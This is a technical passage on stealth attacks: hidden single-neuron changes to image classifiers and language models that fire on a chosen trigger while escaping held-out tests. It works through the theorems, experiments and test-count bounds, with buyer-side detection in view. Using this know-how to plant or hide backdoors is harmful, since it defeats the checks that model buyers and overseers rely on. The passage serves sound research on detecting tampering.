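| 50 | 5.8 trillion | 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁸ |

Exponentially many tests are therefore enough. The number that suffices is 72 times the minimum needed to cover the sphere in 10 dimensions, 171 times in 20 and 502 times in 50. These factors are small compared with the numbers of tests themselves. Running that many tests is still impractical in most cases. Testing a million pictures a second, the buyer would need 19 seconds in 10 dimensions, 84 days in 20 and about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ years in 50.

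The gap between 1.8ⁿ and 1/Ω is much wider, and it grows with dimension because each extra dimension divides the size of a cap by about 3.2. Only part of the gap comes from requiring the tests to reveal every trigger. In 50 dimensions, a buyer who wants to catch only half of all uniformly drawn triggers still needs more than 10²¹ tests, since nearly all of those triggers are close to the surface. Most of the gap comes from the theorem's proof, which counts the short triggers that each test could reveal. Tyukin and colleagues say they did not look for the tightest estimates in 2020, and their later paper has a sharper bound based on caps.

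The buyer can choose the tests at random. A random point on the sphere reveals a given trigger of length 1 with probability Ω, so about 3/Ω random points reveal it with 95% probability. In 10 dimensions that is 790,000 tests. Revealing all triggers with the same set of tests takes more, because random caps are slow to fill the last gaps. In *Covering spheres with spheres*, Dumer avoids this by placing random caps until few gaps remain and then adding caps to close them. A refined version of the method reduces the factor to about (n ln n)/2 when n is large.

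### Which premises hold for real networks

The assumption that feature vectors lie in the unit ball is the least restrictive one. Dividing any finite collection of feature vectors by the length of the longest puts them all in the ball without changing their alignments.

The theorem does not need triggers to be drawn exactly uniformly from feature space, which would be unrealistic because a tamperer usually wants a trigger that serves some purpose, such as a picture of a particular object. It is enough that the density of triggers is nowhere more than C/rⁿ times the uniform density, where C is a constant and r lies between 1/(2γ) and 1. Gorban and colleagues' argument then gives a chance of at least 1 − mC(1/(2rγ))ⁿ that a change escapes detection by m held-out points. Grechuk and colleagues work an example with γ = 0.8, r = 0.75, C = 1 and n = 100. Triggers can then be up to 3.1 trillion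 times as dense in some places as under a uniform draw, and a change still has at least a 99% chance of escaping any held-out set of fewer than 828,180 points. With uniform triggers, that limit is 2.6 × 10¹⁸ points. The growth is still exponential, but its base falls from 1.6 to 1.2.

The guarantee depends on how widely the triggers spread compared with the tests, and more concentrated triggers can remove it altogether. Suppose the trigger has to resemble a certain kind of picture, so that all possible triggers lie in a ball of radius 0.6, while test pictures can lie anywhere in the unit ball. At γ = 0.9 and n = 128, the bound then reaches zero at about 19,000 tests instead of 5 × 10³². At a radius of 0.55, there is no guarantee. But if the test pictures lie in the same small ball as the triggers, measuring alignment from the ball's centre and rescaling restores the original bound.

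The assumption that feature vectors can fill the ball fails for many classifiers. Features that come straight from a ReLU layer are never negative. Only one in 2ⁿ vectors in the ball has no negative entry, so almost every uniformly drawn trigger is one that no picture can produce. If the tamperer instead draws uniformly from the non-negative part, the density there is 2ⁿ times as high, which cancels all the growth in (2γ)ⁿ.

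This is a real loss for the tamperer, not just a gap in the proof. Vectors without negative entries tend to point in roughly the same direction. In 128 dimensions, a typical one has a cosine of about 0.8 with the vector whose entries are all equal. A single test picture with 128 equal features, scaled to length 1, would therefore reveal nearly every such trigger if the change used a ReLU neuron with γ = 0.5, which activates once the alignment reaches 0.75. With γ = 0.9, the change would almost always go undetected on that picture. In their later paper, Tyukin and colleagues acknowledge that ReLU features may leave parts of the space out of reach. They suggest projecting the features onto fewer dimensions, chosen so that small changes to an input can move its feature vector in every remaining direction.

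Other network designs can produce more of the output space. In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) ask whether a network can produce every possible output vector, given the right input. They show that two-layer networks with ReLU neurons cannot produce some outputs under certain parameter settings, and that these settings are too many to dismiss as rare exceptions. Many language models use a layer that rescales its input to a standard size, processes the result and adds the output of that processing to the original input. Such a layer can produce every output. The processed part, f(x), is bounded because its input has a standard size. To produce a target z, the layer needs an input x with x = z − f(x). The right-hand side stays within a fixed distance of z, so it maps a large enough ball around z into itself, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a solution.

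This result is only partly reassuring for the buyer of an image classifier. It allows any list of real numbers as input, while pixel values have a limited range, and it deals mainly with layers whose input and output have the same dimension. It also proves only that a suitable input exists, but the covering argument requires the buyer to find one for each test.

Pictures have discrete pixel values, but this is a smaller obstacle. If the possible pictures were spread evenly over 128 dimensions, each feature would have more than 10⁵⁷ different values. A test also does not have to hit a particular vector exactly, because the neuron acts throughout a region.

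Language models are a harder case because Jiang and Haghtalab's result covers GPT-style models that receive arbitrary vectors, while users can only submit text. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, studied steering, which means adding a vector to a model's internal activations. They proved that, with probability 1, no prompt produces exactly the activations that result. A tester has little need for exact matches, so their experiments are more relevant. They searched for prompts that would reproduce the steered activations on three widely used models and found none that came close. They tried only two search methods, so closer prompts may exist, but a tester cannot assume that text can reach every part of a language model's feature space.

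The tamperer has to submit a real input to trigger the change, so the buyer's tests only need to cover the feature vectors that real inputs can produce. The number of tests needed then depends on how those vectors are spread out, and it can be much smaller than the full dimension n suggests.

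## How narrow a hidden change can be made

The 2020 theorem guarantees the tamperer escape from at most 2ⁿ tests, however selective the change is. In three dimensions that is eight tests, which made classifiers with few features look safe from one-neuron tampering. Tyukin and colleagues removed this limit in *The Feasibility and Inevitability of Stealth Attacks* (first posted in June 2021, revised in January 2023). A tamperer who can give the trigger exactly the feature vector they want can bring the chance of escape as close to 1 as they like in any fixed dimension by raising the selectivity γ.

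### Triggers on the surface of the ball

The limit of 2ⁿ came from short triggers, which a longer test vector can reveal even when γ is almost 1. In the newer theorem, the tamperer draws the trigger at random from the surface of the ball. No test vector can be longer than this trigger, so a test reveals the change only if the cosine of the angle between the two vectors is at least γ. This is harder for the tamperer than using triggers outside the ball, where no test can reveal a trigger more than 1/γ times as long as the longest test vector.

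The triggers that one test could reveal therefore form a cap on the sphere, as in the covering argument, and Ω is again the fraction of the sphere that one cap covers. With m tests, the change escapes with probability at least 1 − mΩ, and

Ω ≈ (1 − γ²)^((n−1)/2) / (γ√(2πn)).

This simplifies the theorem's bound and is accurate to a few per cent in the 20-dimensional case below. In three dimensions there is an exact formula, because a cap's area is proportional to its height. The cap's height is 1 − γ and the whole sphere's is 2, so Ω = (1 − γ)/2. At γ = 0.999999 the cap covers 1/2,000,000 of the sphere, and a buyer with 10,000 test pictures has at most a 0.5% chance of revealing the change. In 20 dimensions at γ = 0.9, the buyer needs about 70 million tests to have a good chance, whereas the minimum from the 2020 theorem was about 127,000.

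The table gives the number of tests at which the guarantee reaches zero.

| Dimension n | Highest possible under the 2020 theorem, 2ⁿ | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 12,500 | 347 million | 11 trillion |
| 20 | about 1 million | 72 million | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ | 4.9 × 10²⁶ |

For a fixed selectivity γ, the number of tests grows exponentially with dimension. At γ = 0.9, each extra dimension multiplies the number by about 2.3 or 2.4. Higher selectivity also requires more tests. Each further 9 in γ, such as going from 0.9 to 0.99, multiplies the number by 10 in three dimensions and by about 3 billion in 20 dimensions.

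These figures slightly overstate the buyer's chance of detecting the change. A ReLU neuron's threshold lies above γ, so the cap that exposes the change is smaller. In the three-dimensional example, it covers 1/4,000,000 of the sphere.

### What narrowness costs

A narrower change requires a steeper neuron, because the neuron's output has to rise from zero at the edge of the cap to a large value Δ at the trigger over a shorter distance. For a ReLU neuron and a trigger of length 1, the steepness, the product of the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, has to be 2Δ/(1 − γ). With Δ = 50, the value in the researchers' experiments, that is 1,000 at γ = 0.9 and 100 million at γ = 0.999999. Tyukin and colleagues derive the same 1/(1 − γ) growth for the weights of a sigmoid neuron.

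The tamperer can avoid extreme weights if the feature space has enough dimensions, because higher dimension can substitute for higher selectivity. To keep the bound positive up to 2 million tests, they need γ = 0.999999 in three dimensions, but only about 0.97 in 10, 0.85 in 20 and 0.4 in 128. In a network with 128 usable dimensions, the change would not need to be especially narrow.

Rounding also limits how narrow a hidden change can be. In the common 16-bit format, numbers just below 1 are about 0.0005 apart, so a network that runs in that format cannot reliably distinguish alignments that differ by a millionth. Tyukin and colleagues treated pixel values as real numbers and did not study how rounding affects their results.

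A very narrow change is also fragile. A ReLU neuron acts within about 18 degrees of the trigger at γ = 0.9, but only within 0.06 degrees at γ = 0.999999. This may not matter to someone who submits the trigger as an exact digital file. But if the picture passes through a camera or a compression program before reaching the classifier, even a slight alteration could make the trigger fail.

### Reachability

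In the theorem, the wanted feature vector is a point drawn from the sphere, but the tamperer has to submit a picture. Tyukin and colleagues call a set of feature vectors reachable to within a distance υ if every point in the set is within υ of some input's feature vector. In their theorem, the trigger has a radius δ, the length of the wanted feature vector as a fraction of the ball's radius, and an accuracy parameter α. The picture's actual feature vector may differ from the wanted one by up to α times the wanted vector's length, so α = 0 means an exact match.

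Misses weaken the guarantee because they spoil the randomness on which it depends. The tamperer chooses the wanted direction at random, so it has no tendency to point towards the buyer's tests. The direction they actually reach may have such a tendency, since the network turns pictures into feature vectors and tests are pictures too. The theorem assumes the worst and widens the cap around each test. Its angle grows from arccos(γδ) to

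arccos(γδ(1 − α)) + arcsin(α).

In the example with 20 dimensions and γ = 0.9, setting α to 0.05 means shortening the trigger by about 5% so that it stays inside the ball even after a miss. The guarantee then reaches zero at fewer than 80,000 tests instead of 72 million. In three dimensions with the same inaccuracy, it reaches zero at about 17 tests even as γ approaches 1. The result that escape can become almost certain in any fixed dimension therefore requires almost exact hits as well as a narrow neuron.

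A badly aimed change can still be hard to expose. The neuron responds to the feature vector that the trigger picture really has, so the trigger region stays just as narrow. But the tamperer can no longer be sure that the region lies away from the tests.

A prompt consists of whole characters, so it can't be changed in small steps the way a picture can. *Stealth edits to large language models* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) therefore studies changes centred on the features of an existing prompt. Such a change matches its trigger exactly, but the prompt determines its direction in feature space. For the random draw, the paper uses random variations of the prompt, so the guarantee depends on how widely the features of those variations spread.

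### Triggers that resemble ordinary pictures

A trigger with a random feature vector might look odd. The second theorem in *The Feasibility and Inevitability of Stealth Attacks* covers triggers that resemble a particular picture. Its bounds are the same, but feature vectors are measured from that picture's feature vector instead of from zero. A trigger closer to the picture has a smaller radius δ, which widens each test's cap because the cap's size depends on the product γδ. With γ = 0.9 and δ = 1/3, the cap extends about 73 degrees from its centre. It covers 35% of the sphere in three dimensions but less than 1 part in 100,000 in 200 dimensions, because nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to 90 degrees from any given direction.

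The radius is so small that the theorem allows little inaccuracy. It has to hold for every possible held-out set, including one whose feature vectors are all in the worst places. The third theorem assumes instead that the buyer draws the tests at random, with feature vectors that lie in a ball and have bounded density. The probability that a feature vector falls in any smaller ball inside the first is at most C times the smaller ball's fraction of the volume.

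Under those conditions, a trigger can fail in two ways. First, its direction may be too close to that of the centre of the tests, as seen from the chosen picture. The chance of this hardly depends on the number of tests, and is about 0.5% in the researchers' example with 200 dimensions, 2,500 tests, C = 100 and α = 0.05. Second, if that doesn't happen, a test can still reveal the change, but only if its feature vector falls in an outlying slice of the ball, which the density bound makes very unlikely. If the trigger's direction is at right angles to the direction of the centre, each test has at most about a 2 in a trillion chance of falling there.

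Tyukin and colleagues compared the two guarantees at γ = 0.9 and δ = 1/3, with the same 200 dimensions, 2,500 tests and C = 100.

| Accuracy parameter α | Least chance of escape, any held-out set | Least chance of escape, random held-out set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.956 | 0.999 |
| 0.05 | 0.105 | 0.990 |
| 0.10 | −17.0 (vacuous) | 0.886 |
| 0.15 | −161.9 (vacuous) | 0.533 |
| 0.20 | −703.2 (vacuous) | 0.148 |

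A negative bound guarantees nothing either way, and −703.2 is no worse for the tamperer than −17.0.

At α = 0.05, the first guarantee would reach zero at about 2,800 tests, slightly more than the 2,500 in the example, while the second would still be about 0.92 with a million tests. The researchers call this concentrational collapse, meaning that a held-out set that is large by the first theorem's standard can be small by the third's. The third theorem also covers triggers that differ from the chosen picture in only a few directions of feature space. With five directions out of 200 and α = 0.05, it guarantees a 62% chance of escape, while the first theorem guarantees nothing.

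No finite C satisfies the density condition if the tests' feature vectors lie in a subspace with fewer than n dimensions, because small balls in that subspace contain far more than their share of the vectors. Features from a ReLU layer are often exactly zero, which puts many vectors in such subspaces. The 0.990 applies to data that fill all 200 dimensions, so a buyer can't assume that a change to an ordinary classifier has the same chance of escaping detection.

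### Tests on digits and photographs

Tyukin and colleagues tried the method on networks that classify handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection. They trained on 7,500 images from a 10,000-image version and held out 2,475. The feature vectors had 200 entries, γ was 0.9 and δ was 1/3. They made 20 changes, each to a separately trained network, and counted a change as escaping detection only if it had no effect on the held-out images.

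When the researchers added a neuron, all 20 changes escaped detection, compared with 17 when they replaced an existing neuron instead. Replacement gives the buyer a second way to detect tampering, because the network also loses whatever the old neuron contributed. That loss matters more in small layers. The researchers trained 100 networks for each of five layer sizes and removed single neurons. Removing the most dispensable neuron changed none of the held-out answers in over 90% of networks with 400 neurons in the layer, but in just over 60% of those with 10.

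They then restricted the triggers to between 32 and 39 dimensions, down from between 109 and 128. Only 10 of the 20 added neurons and 8 of the 20 replacements escaped detection. Accuracy had improved, with α falling from between 0.18 and 0.44 to below 0.12, so it does not explain the drop. When they doubled the trigger radius to 2/3, the counts returned to 20 and 17. The geometry predicts a change in that direction, because in 35 dimensions with exact hits, doubling the radius shrinks a test's cap from about 1/26 of the sphere to about 1/18,000.

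The theorems give cautious bounds, not predictions of the counts. For the first of the 20 original changes, the first theorem puts each test's chance of revealing the change at no more than 15.6%, so it guarantees nothing beyond six tests, yet none of the 2,475 tests revealed it. Even with an exact hit, the guarantee would have reached zero at about 2,030 tests. A buyer who treated the bounds as estimates would greatly overrate the held-out set.

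The results for CIFAR-10 photographs were less favourable to the tamperer. The researchers made 20 changes to a single network, the one with 128 features, by adding a neuron with γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.5. The held-out set was 1,000 pictures from the network's own training data. Thirteen changes had no effect on any of the pictures, and seven affected at least one.

Seven exposures are far more than expected if the triggers could use all 128 dimensions. In that case, with exact hits, 1,000 tests would have had less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of revealing any one change. A typical picture had only about nine non-zero features, so the triggers had far fewer dimensions to use. The experiment also counted any response from the added neuron as an exposure, so a buyer who compared only labels might have missed some of the seven.

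A buyer who tested 10,000 pictures would detect more of these changes than one who tested 1,000, but the experiment does not show how many more. Suppose that 65% of such changes escape 1,000 random pictures. If a random picture has the same probability of triggering each change, that probability is about 0.0004, and about 1% of the changes would escape 10,000 pictures. If instead some changes are easy to expose and the rest almost impossible, the share that escapes could stay near 65%.

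### What samples of 20 can support

The ranges below are exact 95% confidence intervals for the share of such changes that would escape in repeated trials.

| Experiment | Neuron added | Range | Neuron replaced | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 109–128 dimensions, δ = 1/3 | 20 of 20 | 83–100% | 17 of 20 | 62–97% |
| Digits, 32–39 dimensions, δ = 1/3 | 10 of 20 | 27–73% | 8 of 20 | 19–64% |
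| Digits, 30–39 dimensions, δ = 2/3 | 20 of 20 | 83–100% | 17 of 20 | 62–97% |
| Photographs, 128 features, δ = 1/2 | 13 of 20 | 41–85% | no count | |

The samples are large enough to show that hidden changes of this kind often work on real networks. They also support the effect of dimension, because a gap as wide as 20 against 10 would appear less than once in a thousand such comparisons if restricting the triggers made no difference. The gap between 20 and 17 could easily be chance, although there is good reason to expect replacement to be riskier. The results can't establish that escape is nearly certain, because 20 out of 20 is compatible with an exposure rate of 10%. All 20 changes to the photograph classifier were made to one network, so they provide little evidence about how much the result varies between networks.

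Later work has larger samples. In *Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use narrow neurons to mark models so that owners can recognise stolen copies. They tested widely used image classifiers, including ResNet50, with 50 randomly drawn neurons in each layer they examined, and object detectors with 40. No ordinary image produced a stronger response than the trigger in any of the experiments. This is a looser standard than no response at all, since a weaker response could still change a score. Fifty trials without a failure are also consistent with a failure rate of up to about 6% in any one layer.

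The same paper uses data to bound the chance that a particular neuron goes off. If none of m random inputs sets it off, the bound is the smallest value of 1 − (1 − ε)(1 − 2e^(−2mε²)) over all positive ε. This is about 2% for 10,000 inputs and about 0.23% for a million. The rule of three gives 0.03% for 10,000 inputs at 95% confidence. The newer bound needs no separate confidence level, but it shrinks only roughly as 1/√m. A buyer who only wants to limit p does better with the rule of three, which also works without knowing which neuron to watch.

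Sutton and colleagues (2024) made 1,000 changes from each of two collections of factual prompts, one at a time, to three language models. In the middle and later layers, almost none of the other prompts in the collection activated the newly added neuron. False activations were more common in early layers. The changes also disturbed the models' predictions of ordinary text. In later layers, most of this disturbance came from removing an old neuron to make room for the new one.

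## Which dimension counts, and how the data distribution enters

In the theorems, the tester's difficulty depends on n, the length of the feature vector. But a classifier has several properties that people call its dimension, and their values can differ by a factor of hundreds. In the CIFAR-10 network, each picture has 3,072 input values and the feature layer is 128 wide, but an average picture has only 8.87 nonzero features. A fourth quantity, intrinsic dimension, measures how spread out the feature vectors of typical inputs are, and it is more closely tied to the number of tests than the other three.

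### Pixels, layer width and active features

Suppose the company enlarges all its pictures from 32 by 32 pixels to 64 by 64 by copying each pixel into a two-by-two block. The input now has 12,288 dimensions, four times as many as before. If engineers add a first step to the network that averages each block, every enlarged picture gets the same feature vector as the original did. The hidden change then acts on exactly the same pictures, so the buyer needs the same number of tests.

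The number of pixels matters more for adversarial examples than for a neuron added to a late layer, because a perturbation can use every pixel, while the neuron receives only the feature vector. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, reduced high-resolution pictures to four sizes and trained separate networks on each. Networks trained on larger pictures could be fooled with smaller perturbations.

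A wider feature layer does not necessarily make a change harder to find either. If engineers duplicate each of the 128 features, the layer has 256, and every inner product doubles. Alignment is the ratio of two inner products, so it stays the same. A neuron centred on a trigger picture still responds to the same test pictures.

The number of active features is a better guide, but it describes one picture at a time. If all pictures used the same nine features, their feature vectors would occupy only nine dimensions. If each picture's nine features were chosen at random from the 128, about half of all pairs of pictures would share no active features. The inner product of such a pair is zero, so a neuron centred on one picture would never respond to the other. Real networks probably fall between these extremes, because pictures of the same class tend to activate similar features.

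### Intrinsic dimension

In their 2024 work on language models, Sutton and colleagues use a measure based on pairs of inputs. Draw two inputs at random and call their feature vectors x and y. The intrinsic dimension d is

d = −1 − log₂ P(⟨x − y, y⟩ ≥ t),

where P is the probability over random pairs and t is a threshold that depends on how selective the hidden change is.

When t = 0, the condition means that x's alignment with y is at least 1. A neuron centred on y then responds to x at least as strongly as to y, so it cannot separate the two. If the probability that a random pair cannot be separated is 1 in 2,048, d is 10. Each halving of that probability adds 1 to d.

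The definition gives the ordinary dimension when feature vectors fill a ball evenly. For a fixed x, the vectors y that fail to separate from it satisfy |y|² ≤ ⟨x, y⟩, which describes a ball with centre x/2 and radius |x|/2. This ball lies inside the unit ball and takes up (|x|/2)ⁿ of its volume. For a uniformly drawn x, the average of |x|ⁿ is 1/2, so a random pair fails to separate with probability ½ × 2⁻ⁿ, or 2^−(n+1). The definition includes a −1 to cancel the factor of ½, so it gives d = n.

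At one extreme of the scale, all inputs have the same feature vector, so no pair separates and d is −1, the lowest possible value for any t up to 0. At the other, feature vectors are spread evenly over the surface of a sphere. Two different vectors then never have an alignment of 1, so d is infinite at t = 0.

The second case matters because many language models rescale their feature vectors to a fixed length before a layer processes them. For these models the threshold must be below zero, and a pair fails to separate if the angle between its two vectors is small enough. For a neuron that acts at alignments above a, Sutton and colleagues' threshold is equivalent to t = 2(a² − 1). They set a to 0.995, the level at which a ReLU neuron with γ = 0.99 becomes active. Such a neuron responds to feature vectors within 5.7 degrees of its trigger, and a pair fails to separate if the angle between its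 vectors is less than twice that, about 11.5 degrees.

Clusters make the intrinsic dimension small, even in a wide layer. For example, an image classifier might map every picture of a class to the same feature vector, with the ten class vectors at right angles to one another. If the classes are equally common, a random pair of pictures fails to separate one time in ten, so d is about 2.3 whether the layer has 10 features or 10,000.

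### From random pairs to the number of tests

Sutton and colleagues prove that a random prompt activates a change made for one particular prompt with probability at most

2^−(1+d)/2.

The argument compares two independently drawn prompts. Let p be the probability that a random prompt activates the change, so both prompts activate it with probability p². When both do, their feature vectors each lie within 5.7 degrees of the trigger's, so they are within about 11.5 degrees of each other and fail to separate. By the definition of d, a random pair fails to separate with probability 2^(−(1+d)). So p² is at most 2^(−(1+d)), and taking the square root gives the bound p ≤ 2^(−(1+d)/2).

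At d = 20, p is at most 1 in 1,448. By the sampling law, a tester then needs at least about 4,300 random prompts to detect the change with 95% probability. At d = 40, p is at most 1 in 1.48 million, and the minimum is about 4.4 million prompts. The minimum doubles with every two extra dimensions, so it grows exponentially in d, though more slowly than it grew in n in the earlier theorems.

The bound includes a square root because it has to cover every possible trigger, including one in the middle of the densest cluster. Suppose that one prompt in a thousand belongs to a group with nearly identical feature vectors, and that every other prompt separates from all the rest. Two random prompts both fall in the group one time in a million, which makes d about 18.9 and the bound exactly 1 in 1,000. A change centred on the group reaches this bound, and the tester can detect it with about 3,000 prompts.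 No prompt triggers a change centred far from all of them, even though d is the same for both changes.

A tester can therefore use the intrinsic dimension to show that a planned test is too short, but not that it is long enough, because a high d forces p to be small while a low d only allows p to be large.

A companion theorem covers a tamperer who draws the trigger at random. For any fixed test prompt, the chance that it activates the change is again at most 2^−(1+d)/2, but d now describes the distribution of possible triggers. The chance that at least one of m test prompts reveals the change is at most m times that bound. If the triggers have d = 40, the tamperer escapes 10,000 tests at least 99.3% of the time, however the tester chose the prompts. If they have d = 20, the guaranteed escape rate falls to about zero at 1,448 tests. If the possible triggers are slight variations of a single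 prompt, d may be low.

### Results for three language models

Sutton and colleagues tested their bound on Llama 3 8B, GPT-J and Mamba 1.4B, the three models in which they made one-prompt changes. They placed changes in every fourth layer and estimated d from 20,000 Wikipedia extracts of 2 to 100 tokens (words or parts of words). The intrinsic dimension was low in the early layers, where false activations were more common, and highest about halfway through the models.

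A larger test used a block of 10,000 neurons added to one layer of each model, with each neuron tuned to a different factual prompt. The table compares the bound for a single neuron with the share of other prompts that activated any of the 10,000. The intrinsic dimensions are calculated from the published bounds.

| Model and layer | Test prompts | Intrinsic dimension d | Highest possible rate for one neuron | Observed rate for the whole block | Fewest tests for 95% detection of one neuron |
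|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, layer 17 | Wikipedia | 20 | 0.07% | 0 | 4,300 |
| | other factual prompts | 17 | 0.18% | 0.08% | 1,700 |
| GPT-J, layer 18 | Wikipedia | 17 | 0.22% | 0 | 1,400 |
| | other factual prompts | 16 | 0.27% | 0.02% | 1,100 |
| Mamba 1.4B, layer 33 | Wikipedia | 21 | 0.05% | 0 | 6,000 |
| | other factual prompts | 14 | 0.48% | 0.06% | 620 |

Llama 3 8B has feature vectors of length 4,096, so an intrinsic dimension of 20 is about half a per cent of the layer's width. A tester who used d = 4,096 in the 2020 theorem would conclude that no amount of testing could reveal a change. With d = 20, the bound does not rule out detecting one with a few thousand prompts.

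The observed rates suggest that a few thousand prompts would usually be far too few. In the Llama block, 0.08% of factual prompts activated at least one of the 10,000 neurons. If each activated only one, the average neuron responds to about one prompt in 12 million, and a tester would need about 37 million prompts to detect it. The bound is thousands of times higher because it has to hold even for the worst-placed trigger. Results were similar on a third source of text, the Pile, which is a large collection of training text. Sutton and colleagues built separate neurons for 1,000 factual prompts, in layer 21 for Llama and in the same layers as before for the other two models, and tested them on documents from the Pile. They found no false activations on 9,710 documents for Llama and 8,640 for GPT-J, and an average rate of about 0.016% on 10,000 for Mamba.

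The intrinsic dimension also depends on how selective the change is. Lowering the alignment at which a neuron acts from 0.995 to 0.95 raised the bound on factual prompts to 10% or more in most layers, which corresponds to a d of less than 6. A ReLU neuron with γ = 0.9 becomes active at an alignment of 0.95, so the γ used in most of the earlier examples would guarantee a tamperer very little in these models.

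The intrinsic dimension also depends on how a layer prepares its feature vectors. The added blocks subtract the average feature vector before rescaling, which removes whatever all prompts have in common and spreads out the rest. For GPT-J's layer 18, this gives an intrinsic dimension of 16.7, compared with 13.9 in the feature space of GRACE, an earlier method for editing models. This difference of 2.8 makes the minimum number of tests about 2.6 times as large.

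### How many prompts it takes to measure d

Estimating d means counting the pairs that fail to separate, so the sample size limits how high the estimate can go. 20,000 prompts form about 200 million pairs. If one pair fails to separate, the estimate of d is 26.6. If none does, we can conclude only that d is probably near 26.6 or higher. We therefore can't use a sample of this size to estimate an intrinsic dimension much above 27. The buyer's 10,000 pictures form 50 million pairs, which lowers the limit to about 25.

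At d = 40, a tester needs about 2.1 million prompts to expect a single unseparated pair, nearly half the 4.4 million that is the minimum needed to detect a change at that dimension. Measuring a high intrinsic dimension therefore takes a similar amount of data to the smallest test that could be adequate, although it requires only the model's feature vectors and no reference model.

### Nearest-neighbour measurements of newer models

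Most published figures for intrinsic dimension use another definition, based on the distances from a point to its nearest neighbours. In k dimensions, the volume within distance r of a point grows as the kth power of r. In high dimensions the second-nearest neighbour is therefore hardly farther away than the nearest. The median ratio of the two distances is 2^(1/k), which is 1.41 in two dimensions and 1.035 in 20. Estimators calculate k from the observed ratios.

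By this measure too, language models spread their inputs out most in the middle layers. Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, examined 28 open-weight models answering multiple-choice questions. The estimated dimension was low in early layers, rose to a peak and fell again, although the layer width stayed constant. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) reports the same rise and fall in Llama 3, using a translation dataset with 483 sentences per language and an estimator designed for small samples.

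Nearest-neighbour dimension estimates are unsuitable for the formula 2^−(1+d)/2 because they measure how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance, not how many inputs lie within a given distance. A set of feature vectors could have a nearest-neighbour dimension of 20 yet lie entirely within 5.7 degrees of one direction. A neuron centred on that direction would respond to every prompt, and the pair-based measure would correctly give d = −1.

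The nearest-neighbour figures also have problems. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) shows that common estimators greatly underestimate high dimensions. It also proves that the estimates do not follow the true dimension from layer to layer. Almost every layer of a neural network can stretch distances by only a limited factor, and such a map can't increase the dimension of the data. The true dimension therefore never rises from one layer to the next, but the estimates do, including the paper's own for Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B.

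This proof does not apply to the pair-based measure, which estimates the probability of a particular event and can rise. For instance, a layer that doubles small angles moves some pairs from less than 11.5 degrees apart to more than that. This raises d, although the data have no more degrees of freedom than before.

Both kinds of measure depend on the choice of inputs. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (2026), Osman, Baroni and Macocco found that nouns had a higher nearest-neighbour dimension than prepositions in Qwen3-8B when the sample contained over 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. The order reversed when they used 25 words of each kind, with 400 passages per word.

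The reason is that passages ending in the same word have similar feature vectors. Osman and colleagues varied the number of distinct final nouns in samples of 10,000 passages, which they ran through eight models with up to 12 billion parameters. With few nouns, nearly all of a passage's neighbours ended in the same noun, so the estimate reflected how much context changes the representation of one word. With many nouns, the neighbours ended in other words, and the estimate reflected how the representations of different words are arranged. The estimate switched from the first to the second when the number of passages per noun equalled the number of neighbours the estimator used.

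The same clustering would affect the pair-based measure. As an extreme case, suppose that two prompts fail to separate exactly when they end in the same word. A test set with 25 equally common final words would have d = 3.6, and one with 2,500 would have d = 10.3. To use the bound, a tester therefore has to measure d on the prompts the test will draw from, since a figure published for the same model on other text may be several dimensions off.

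### Density, clusters and low-dimensional data

The older theorems assume that the data distribution satisfies a condition called smeared absolute continuity. A distribution is absolutely continuous if it gives no probability to regions of zero volume. The smeared version also limits how much probability a small region can hold as the dimension n grows, by requiring that the density never exceed C/rⁿ times the uniform density, where C and r are the same for every n. Tyukin and colleagues needed this condition in 2020 for a theorem on adversarial examples. For hidden changes, it matters when the trigger is fixed and the buyer draws the tests at random.

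If a ReLU neuron acts at alignments above 0.95 and its trigger lies on the surface of the unit ball, the feature vectors it responds to fit inside a smaller ball of radius 0.312. If the test pictures satisfy the density condition, the trigger probability is at most C × (0.312/r)ⁿ. With n = 128, C = 1 and r = 0.5, that is less than 1 in 10²⁶, even though the density can be up to 2¹²⁸ times the uniform density in places. The data can therefore be far from uniform without helping the tester, but the tamperer loses this guarantee if r is too small. At r = 0.3, for example, the ratio 0.312/r is greater than 1 and the bound no longer limits the probability.

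Natural pictures, measured pixel by pixel, do not satisfy the condition with a fixed r. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues enclosed all the pictures of a class in a box aligned with the directions in which the pictures varied. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the sides of the boxes for vegetable seeds had a geometric mean of about 0.45 for pictures of 32 by 32 pixels and about 0.05 for 96 by 96. Since all the probability is inside the box, r can't be larger than this mean if C = 1, so r keeps shrinking as the pictures grow. They had to add many altered copies of each picture to compute the volumes, so the exact values depend on those alterations. The trend makes sense because most of the extra pixels in a larger picture nearly repeat their neighbours.

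If the data lie in a subspace, no finite C works. Suppose the feature vectors of all test pictures have length at most 1 and spread evenly over nine of the 128 dimensions. If the trigger lies in the same nine dimensions, the chance that a random picture activates the neuron is at most 0.312⁹, or about 1 in 36,000. The buyer then needs at least 107,000 tests. That is a lot, but it is possible with a working reference model. If the data filled all 128 dimensions, the minimum would be more than 10⁶⁴.

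If the trigger has a component outside those nine dimensions, only the part inside them contributes to the inner product, because the test pictures have no outside component. If the inside part is shorter than 0.95, no test picture can reach an alignment of 0.95, and the trigger probability is exactly zero. For a trigger of length 1, an outside component of just over 0.312 is enough. The tamperer still needs a real input that produces such a feature vector, and many networks may have none. Where one exists, data with few dimensions make the change easier to hide, although they make it harder to hide when the trigger resembles the test pictures.

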